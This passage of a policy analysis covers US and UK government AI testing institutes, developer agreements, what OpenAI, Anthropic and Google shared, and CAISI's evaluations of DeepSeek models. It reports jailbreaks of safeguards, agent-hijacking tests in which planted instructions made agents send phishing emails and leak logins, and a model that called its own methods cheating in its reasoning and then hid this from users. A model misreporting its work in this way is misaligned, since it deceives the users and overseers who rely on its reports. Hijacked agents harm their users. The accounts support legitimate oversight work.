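The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. More than a dozen of the plan's recommendations name CAISI (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

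The most important recommendation for CAISI in the White House's AI Action Plan is to test frontier models for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies with expertise in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons would help. Lutnick's examples had not included the last three. The White House's stated reason for testing American models was that the US leads in AI, so the dangers in its models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. On this view, a developer that hands over a model is helping the government anticipate foreign threats, which a company may find easier to accept than an inspection of its own conduct. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the section on these evaluations first among the parts that excited Bullock and his colleagues at the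 Institute for Law & AI.

The White House gave CAISI many other jobs:

- publishing evaluations of Chinese models, "as appropriate", for censorship and Communist Party talking points
- working with intelligence agencies and others to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- helping American developers to protect their work from hackers and insider threats
- advising on standards for high-security data centres, on an AI standard for the intelligence agencies, and on the response to AI incidents
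- writing guidelines for other agencies' tests and bringing agencies and researchers together at least twice a year
- joining a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack

The DARPA programme brings back part of the old safety agenda, since a researcher worried about losing control of AI would want much of the same work done. The White House wrote that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

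CAISI's job of protecting developers could help build trust. A company whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stolen loses a very large investment, so CAISI would be offering something valuable in return for access. But to get this help, the company has to describe its weak points to the government. The work on foreign intelligence may make outsiders more doubtful about CAISI's independence, because a body that presents itself as a measurement office is helping to collect secrets.

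The White House wanted regulators to explore, over time, using evaluations when applying existing law to AI. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations but its evaluations could "form the impetus for eventual regulations". Lutnick had promised not to regulate, but he could not bind other agencies or a future administration. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise sharing no more than necessary.

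CAISI's budget was a small fraction of what IFP thought all these jobs would cost.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, bringing the total to five developers. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, already had agreements, which NIST had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. NIST did not say when it renegotiated them, which terms changed, or whether either company had objected.

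Comparing this announcement with the one NIST made in August 2024 is the closest one can get to comparing the old and new terms.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of access | Before and after public release | Before and after public release |
| Stated purpose | Research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Research on capabilities, AI security and national-security risks |
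| Feedback | Possible safety improvements, suggested in collaboration with the UK institute | "Voluntary product improvements", with no mention of the UK |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Other US agencies | Not mentioned | Evaluators from across government may take part |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | The agreements allow for it |

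The comparison is rough because a press release may not include every term of an agreement. The 2024 memoranda may have allowed classified tests or tests of models with reduced safeguards without NIST mentioning it. The 2026 press release doesn't mention Britain, but that doesn't mean the partnership had ended, since the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July. NIST certainly changed how it described the work, from "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" in 2024 to national security and international competition in 2026.

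Lutnick's list had CAISI leading unclassified evaluations, so the allowance for classified testing goes beyond it. Presumably another agency would lead the classified testing, or CAISI's staff would take part as guests, but NIST didn't explain.

The other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which predates the security remit. The Biden administration founded it on 20 November 2024, with the AI Safety Institute as chair, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its first members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects ranged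 from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

The NSA was already involved when the institute still had "Safety" in its name, so Lutnick's changes can't explain why security agencies joined. The changes may, however, have encouraged the taskforce's growth to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. The total is hard to interpret because NIST counted tests before and after release together with other research, and gave no breakdown by company or year. It may also include work done under the old name. It can't be compared with UK AISI's figure of more than 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations. NIST published the total on the day it announced the three new agreements, so the total can't be used to measure what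 those agreements added.

### Why three more developers signed

The number of participating developers rose from two to five under the security remit, which is the best evidence that the new remit did not drive companies away. It is much weaker evidence that the remit attracted them, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not join until eleven months after Lutnick announced it.

Political pressure fits the timing better. Axios noted that the announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering executive action on AI, including government clearance of new models before release. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, but they may have expected such a measure. A developer that expects compulsory checks has reason to show that voluntary ones work, much as British developers did while Kyle was promising a law. The centre was also moving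 closer to the president. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A company that signed with CAISI that spring may have been thinking mainly of its standing with the White House. Another possible motive is worry about what the newest models, including Claude Mythos, could do.

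A developer can sign an agreement without sharing a model, so the frequent supply of versions with reduced safeguards is better evidence of trust. A developer that expected leaks would be reckless to hand one over. But NIST didn't say which companies had done so or exactly how often. It published no such figure for 2024 either, so outsiders can't tell whether the practice became more common after the renaming.

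The larger gap is in the terms, because NIST's announcement includes no limits on what the government may do with the results, how long it may keep a model or test records, or who else may receive them. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA may use a weakness it finds during a test, whether officials who buy military software can read the reports, or whether CAISI needs a company's permission to send findings to the UK. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the reported removal of documentation about the agreements. The White House completed a testing framework that month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

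### Classified facilities and wider access

Some tests require classified information. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, someone has to know whether it is correct, and the people who know work in places like the Energy Department's laboratories. Most of a developer's own staff lack the security clearance to check such answers, so a company that wants to know how dangerous its model's worst abilities are has to let cleared experts examine the model.

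Classified facilities can also reassure a developer about theft. A model with reduced safeguards is probably safer in a building designed to hold state secrets than on an ordinary office network, and staff there have passed background checks and can go to prison for leaking classified information. A company that would refuse to send such a model to a university might send it there. A less admirable attraction is that rivals, journalists and customers are unlikely to read classified results.

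Wider access within government could have the opposite effect. Each additional agency is one more place from which a model, or a report on how to defeat its safeguards, might leak. The agencies also have different interests. The NSA gathers intelligence from foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret. The Defense Department buys AI, and a company could lose a contract because of a poor result. The White House's Action Plan also recommends that the government buy only from developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias". A developer might reasonably wonder whether something a tester noticed during a cyber evaluation could come up in a political dispute.

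The Commerce Department said that CAISI would work regularly with its Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. CAISI has no legal powers and can't stop a company from selling anything, but the bureau can restrict sales abroad. A developer therefore has to consider that evidence it volunteers to CAISI may reach the bureau.

NIST has not reported any such use of test results, and a well-written agreement could prevent most of it. For example, developers could insist that visiting evaluators use a model only on the company's own servers, or that CAISI withhold results from officials who award contracts. The five developers know whether they obtained such terms.

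## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared for testing, 2025 to August 2026

The agreements are secret, but developers have published a fair amount about what they shared. If the security remits had damaged trust, the companies would presumably have given UK AISI less after February 2025 and CAISI less after June 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents suggest the opposite, at least for UK AISI. Google's record of sharing is worse, though UK AISI's new remit is probably not the reason.

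### The accounts of September 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two institutes. UK AISI posted a note about both accounts the same day, so the three had evidently coordinated.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two separate projects. In one, CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites on its user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how OpenAI had built the system, and they attacked the product after its release in July. They found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that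 worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI worked on biology. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- "helpful-only" models, with certain protections removed
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger
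- tests with some protections switched off, so that it could examine the others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities or groups of them and wrote a detailed report on each. The two teams met roughly weekly until GPT-5 came out in August. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the AI models that screen conversations. It gave no repair times for the vulnerabilities.

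The difference between a fix within one business day and one with no stated time means little, because retraining a classifier probably takes longer than closing an ordinary software hole. The counts are also hard to compare, because CAISI examined the security of one product while UK AISI spent about three months on a whole system of safeguards.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar depth of access but gives fewer numbers. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch attempts to get round Claude's protections. The tests covered models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with prototype safeguards it had not yet deployed. It also shared details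 of how the safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities, and real-time classifier scores. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

Anthropic reported "a range of vulnerabilities" but gave no total or repair times. It had patched some of them. One finding led it to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that fault alone would have left related ones open. When it published the account, it was still using a more recent finding to improve its defences. Anthropic mostly credited "government red-teamers" as a group, so readers can't tell which institute found what.

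The institutes confirmed this account in outline. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI thanked both companies for "non-public tooling and safeguard details". NIST (2025) credited the security improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with" UK AISI. Neither institute gave its own count of weaknesses, so the figures come only from OpenAI.

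The timing suggests that the new remits didn't frighten these companies. OpenAI began the biological work with UK AISI three months after Peter Kyle renamed it. Its July project with CAISI, which OpenAI called "a new kind of collaboration", came a month after Howard Lutnick's announcement. Anthropic wrote that its relationship with the institutes began as "initial consultations" and grew into giving them continuing access at various stages of development.

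It is harder to tell whether the security remits helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the institutes' knowledge of national security, as one would expect if a security focus made government testers more useful. But OpenAI was also launching a product that could act inside its users' accounts. That gave it more reason than before to want skilled outsiders to attack the product, and it might have asked an institute with "safety" in its name for the same help.

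### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). In April, Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than its existing ones. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But by then, TIME reported, Google had opened the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

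Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a fuller, 17-page version on 28 April. In the fuller version, Google reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas that included hacking, so an institute with a security remit would want to see the model early. Google also wrote that "third-party external testers" had examined it, but didn't name them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and made the accusation in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Their complaint concerned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other developers had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

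PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) cites three of Google's promises: to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators taking part as appropriate; to be open about its testing; and to disclose how outsiders such as governments were involved, if at all. In the letter, parliamentarians asked Google to accept that a publicly accessible model is a deployed one, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders testing each model, with dates.

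Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". A spokesperson said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google had not answered when a reporter asked earlier whether the institute had tested the model. The spokesperson now confirmed that it had, but didn't say when. TIME established that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March, though Google gave no exact date.

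Whether Google broke its promise on testing depends mainly on whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. If it doesn't, UK AISI may have had the model before Google deployed it, but that reading is strained for a product open to hundreds of millions of people. Even if it does count, Google's promise to involve independent evaluators "as appropriate" did not oblige it to give UK AISI every model in advance. The accusation of secrecy is easier to support, because Google had promised to explain how governments took part but did not mention UK AISI in its April document.

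The change of remit probably had little to do with this. Google said nothing to suggest that it distrusted the renamed institute, and its explanation suggests commercial hurry. Other companies were also slow to publish that year. OpenAI took 22 days to issue a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, released in July, when the letter came out. Publishing late is different from sharing late with a government, but it is consistent with companies rushing to release products. MPs had also complained about late access before the institute was renamed. Google hasn't published the dates on which UK AISI received Google's earlier models, which would be needed to show that the company had become less willing to share.

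### Google DeepMind's research agreement

On 11 December 2025 Google DeepMind and the British government published two related commitments. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. A separate memorandum with UK AISI covers joint research.

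The government did not define "priority", though the word is encouraging after the dispute. The published text doesn't specify whether UK AISI will receive models before release, how long before, or whether it will get versions with fewer safeguards. It also includes nothing the parliamentarians had asked for. A company could reasonably claim to have given UK AISI priority if it provided a model on the day of release, ahead of other outside researchers.

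The research agreement added joint studies to the testing. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two teams would write papers together. They would study how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects its users' emotions and the economy. AISI's shorter announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, did not include the emotional effects among the initial subjects.

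This could give British researchers a closer view of Google's models than an ordinary test would. But they would be working as Google's partners, and Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, asked whether UK AISI could still test a partner's models objectively. William Isaac, who directs Google DeepMind's work on responsibility, did not answer directly. He said that the agreement set up "a separate kind of relationship" from the company's other dealings with the institute. He added that the research would look at future questions rather than present models, that the researchers would publish their results, and that neither side would pay the other.

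Isaac's points reduce the worry but don't remove it. Publishing the joint papers lets others check them, but doesn't help anyone check a private test of the next Gemini. A tester who hopes to write another paper with Google has a reason to be tactful, with or without payment. Separate staff for testing and joint research would help, but neither organisation said in its announcement whether it would have them. The broader memorandum also gives the government a stake in Google's success, as it already had in Anthropic's, because the government hopes to use Gemini in schools and public services. However, DSIT wrote into the memorandum that taking part would give Google no advantage in bidding for government contracts.

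Isaac and Larter also wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its "most capable models". They named the private testers Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those who had examined Gemini 3, then the company's newest model. They didn't say when UK AISI had received Gemini 3 or what the institute had found. CAISI had no announced agreement with Google DeepMind until May 2026.

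### The record by model

System cards for the 2026 models allow a rough comparison with 2025. The table's entries for Claude Opus, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 come from the September 2025 accounts. The table stops in August 2026 because after that the White House began to affect what British testers received. In September, Anthropic did not give them Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

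| Model | Institute named | Access | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None in the April card; Google later named UK AISI | The model, after release | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Both | Unprotected to fully protected versions, prototypes, safeguard designs | A range of weaknesses, with no total |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Two vulnerabilities |
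| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | UK AISI | Helpful-only models, prototypes, internal policy, monitors' reasoning | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI | Launch version and one that refused less | Stronger than earlier GPT models on cyber tests |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Launch version and one that refused less; safeguards | Top performer on narrow cyber tasks; one universal jailbreak |
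| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | UK AISI, according to Transformer | No details in Transformer's account | Multiple vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AISI | Early access, full reasoning, monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier results | Universal jailbreaks in every round; stronger cyber abilities than GPT-5.5 |

UK AISI's access to OpenAI's models clearly did not shrink. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the institute could read the full written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, but not that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. This is the best direct evidence that access grew from one model to the next.

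Besides testing for weapons and hacking risks, UK AISI used this access to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately do poor work when asked to help with AI safety research. It found no confirmed case in its ordinary tests. It was more worried by what the model did when given tasks it could not honestly complete. The model often described its own methods as cheating in its reasoning, then played them down or left them out of its report to the user. Testers who had seen only the finished answers would have missed much of this. OpenAI was therefore willing to share sensitive material for testing risks from the model itself, a part of the British remit that Kyle had mentioned only near the end of his letter.

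OpenAI gave private companies much of the same access. Four red-teaming organisations, which started work on 3 June 2026, also saw the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live results. OpenAI had evidently become more open with outside testers in general, and a government security remit can't explain why it was open with private testers.

The cards also contain findings unfavourable to the companies. In April OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't confirm that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration problem. OpenAI wrote that the launch version had blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside tests.

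UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks reported to it, and released the model. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that expectation, especially as it called these safeguards its "most robust yet". The case also shows that, under voluntary testing, a company can release a model even after the institute warns it to expect more jailbreaks.

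### CAISI's absence from the later cards

Transformer observed that the latest cards don't credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities. That is correct for GPT-5.6, and if anything Transformer understated the difference between CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI gave UK AISI separate sections on cyber abilities, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, but gave CAISI no section. For Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the claim relies on Transformer's reading of the card. Anthropic named another outside tester in that card, the non-profit METR, whose results agreed with the company's view that the model remained well below its engineers at AI research.

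The two institutes often did different jobs, which explains the lack of vulnerabilities from CAISI better than an inability to find them does. CAISI had found two in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier, and OpenAI had described them in detail. For GPT-5.5, CAISI measured the model's abilities in cyber-attacks and biology, while UK AISI measured cyber abilities and also attacked the safeguards. Measuring abilities produces a score, and the people who find vulnerabilities in safeguards are mostly those assigned to break them.

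But that doesn't explain why CAISI had two sections in the April card and none in July. CAISI's small size is a poor explanation too, because CAISI was just as small in April, though its size probably does limit how many models it can attack in depth.

Timing may explain part of it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company had to take it offline, so the results may have come too late to be included in the card. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.6.

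Alternatively, CAISI may have tested the models, but its results stayed private. In June 2026, between the releases of the two OpenAI cards, the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its own assessments. This explanation fits the dates best. However, nobody has shown that the order also covered results published by developers, and CAISI or the companies may have had other reasons for leaving the results out, such as classified methods.

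It is also possible that OpenAI stopped giving CAISI early models, or gave it less to work with. Other documents are some evidence against a general break with CAISI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from 2026, still cites testing partnerships with both institutes, and Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments names CAISI alongside UK AISI and METR. These statements may refer mainly to older work, and although they show that the companies were still happy to be associated with CAISI, they don't show that it received GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5.

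### How far the developers' documents can be trusted

Developers choose which findings to publish and how to describe them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger than before, and stressed that the testers had help that real attackers would lack. Both statements are plausible, but they are also what OpenAI would want worried customers to read. In a short note that day, UK AISI neither repeated nor disputed them.

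OpenAI's accounts of UK AISI's tests contain small inconsistencies that outsiders can't resolve. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In July it reported two out of ten for the same model. UK AISI may have run the test again, perhaps with a larger budget, but OpenAI did not explain the change. OpenAI also gave a starting date for the private testers of GPT-5.6 but not for UK AISI, so readers can't work out how long the institute had to test the model. OpenAI has itself argued that good reports of outside tests should disclose what resources the testers had.

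Researchers can at least judge developers' system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how open and verifiable that card is compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not set out to test the models, and such a comparison can't reveal results that a developer left out.

A developer's silence does not prove that an institute had no access to a model. Google's April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not say that UK AISI had seen the model, but Google later said that it had. Silence about CAISI's access to GPT-5.6 likewise does not prove that it had none.

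The record also makes companies that publish little look better. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes deep access and wrote about the many faults the institutes found. A reader who counted published weaknesses would rank their models below Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google published no UK AISI findings, and below Grok 4, which had no safety report in August 2025.

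## The US centre's reports on Chinese models

American developers largely control what the public learns about CAISI's tests of their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai don't have this control, because they release open models that CAISI can test without their consent. All the assessments of individual models that NIST lists from the CAISI period are of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

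These reports are a good test of whether CAISI is seen as independent. CAISI would not lose access to models by embarrassing DeepSeek, so it has no need to be tactful. But examining adversaries' AI is part of its mandate, its minister wants American AI to dominate, and the American companies that lend it unreleased models compete with the Chinese companies it criticises. Sceptical readers will therefore suspect it of exaggerating the flaws of Chinese models, whereas they would suspect it of leniency when it tests American ones.

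Politicians had also asked for the work. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China urged Howard Lutnick to give the institute a larger role in countering Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Select Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025). In August, seven Republican senators led by Ted Budd asked him to investigate Chinese open models, MeriTalk reported. In their letter, they asked about backdoors and about personal data reaching China (Office of Senator Young, 2025).

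### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published its first big evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

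V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini delivered similar results to DeepSeek at a 35% lower cost on average.

In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.

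CAISI wrote its own test of alignment with Chinese government positions because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The test had 190 political questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's headline was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported rates of 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, and the 5% figure sounds much less alarming than "four times as many".

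NIST's key findings do not report a backdoor, although the senators had asked about one. This is modest evidence of CAISI's independence, since an institute that only wanted to please Congress might have hinted at one. CAISI could not have answered the question of whether data reached China, because it ran the downloaded weights itself and did not use DeepSeek's service.

### One result and the wording around it

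The hijacking result shows how the framing differed from the measurement. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting malicious instructions in something the agent will read while doing a job, such as an email or a web page. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, hides such instructions in the data, and counts how often the agent follows them. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

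The figure of 12 is a ratio, and NIST's summary omits the two rates behind it. The problem would be moderate if the lower rate were 1% and the higher 12%, but severe if they were 5% and 60%.

The test set-up also affects what the ratio means. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report, describes the set-up for its security tests. American closed models ran with the protections the public gets, such as filters around the model, while the Chinese models ran with nothing added. The comparison is realistic for a company that hosts a Chinese model on its own servers, since it also starts with no added protections, though it could add its own filters. The comparison is less useful for judging the model alone.

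NIST warned of possible risks to application developers, consumers and national security, which is reasonable if many Americans are building agents on DeepSeek. Lutnick went much further, praising a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and saying the weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only three models from one company, and an equally weak American model would send the same phishing emails. CAISI later found a counterexample to Lutnick's claim. None of the publicly available attacks it tried in 2026 hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, although American closed models resisted for longer against attacks that CAISI developed itself.

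If an American model had performed the same way, its score would presumably have been the same, because counting hijacked agents doesn't depend on who made them, but the wording would probably have been different. The institute had earlier run hijacking tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which NIST introduced as one of the best models at resisting such attacks. NIST later described the post about those tests as part of its "efforts to improve agent hijacking evaluations". When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, NIST presented the outcome as a security improvement, whereas DeepSeek's flaws were described as "shortcomings and risks".

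Some of that difference is fair. OpenAI could fix its product quickly, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a warning about them is more useful. But that reason applies to insecure open models from any country, and Lutnick's warning was about foreign ones.

### The critics of the 2025 report

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points deserve an answer.

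He objected that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce. The usual reply is that developers may train on public tests, accidentally or deliberately, inflating their models' scores. A private test is harder to game but also harder to check, so outsiders have to trust CAISI. That is hard to do when the commerce secretary is announcing the results as a national victory.

Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. If open models generally have weaker protections, CAISI may have attributed to DeepSeek a weakness that open models share. He overstated this, because CAISI did include gpt-oss, an open American model that he considers "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Still, one such model is not much to compare against, and NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers can't tell from it how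 gpt-oss did.

He is less persuasive about local use. He accused NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, with the downloaded weights, which don't send data anywhere. Running a model locally removes the worry about data, but a malicious email can still hijack the model, which was among the risks CAISI tested.

His best point is that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. It asked them the same political questions as DeepSeek, and the comparison shows that DeepSeek's answers were unusual. But the questions were based on a list of Chinese government claims, so they can't show whether a model repeats the US government's claims. CAISI would be badly placed to test for that, because it would be grading companies on how readily their models contradict the government that employs its staff.

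Independent researchers are more convincing on this subject, and they broadly agree with CAISI about the Chinese models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study that tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for the Western ones. Refusing to answer is different from repeating a false claim, so the study doesn't confirm CAISI's fourfold figure, but it does make it unlikely that CAISI invented the problem.

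### DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026

The next DeepSeek report was much drier. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and published no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or Chinese government positions.

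CAISI calculated the eight months using item response theory, a statistical method designed for school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The ratio between two models' odds of success is therefore the same on every task. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

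A single number hides a very uneven record:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Software engineering, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering, private test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
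| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Most of the gap comes from the last three rows, so the choice of benchmarks matters a lot. DeepSeek had reported results on a different selection, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI responded to the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it had committed to its overall set of tests in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly, and both steps are good practice. The cyber score is the least reliable entry because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

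The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between US and Chinese models, and contrasted this with an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap was roughly constant. CAISI did not write that the gap was widening, only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months. Two indexes built from different tests can also disagree without anyone being biased.

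The cost result is the best evidence that CAISI was not simply writing what Lutnick wanted. Seven months after NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, CAISI reported roughly the opposite. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Even the cost comparison depends on which American model is chosen. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a model of similar cyber ability. On cyber tasks that both solved reliably, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's comparison is useful for finding the cheapest adequate American model, while UK AISI's is more useful for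 estimating what an attack would cost.

### Kimi K3 and the British partner

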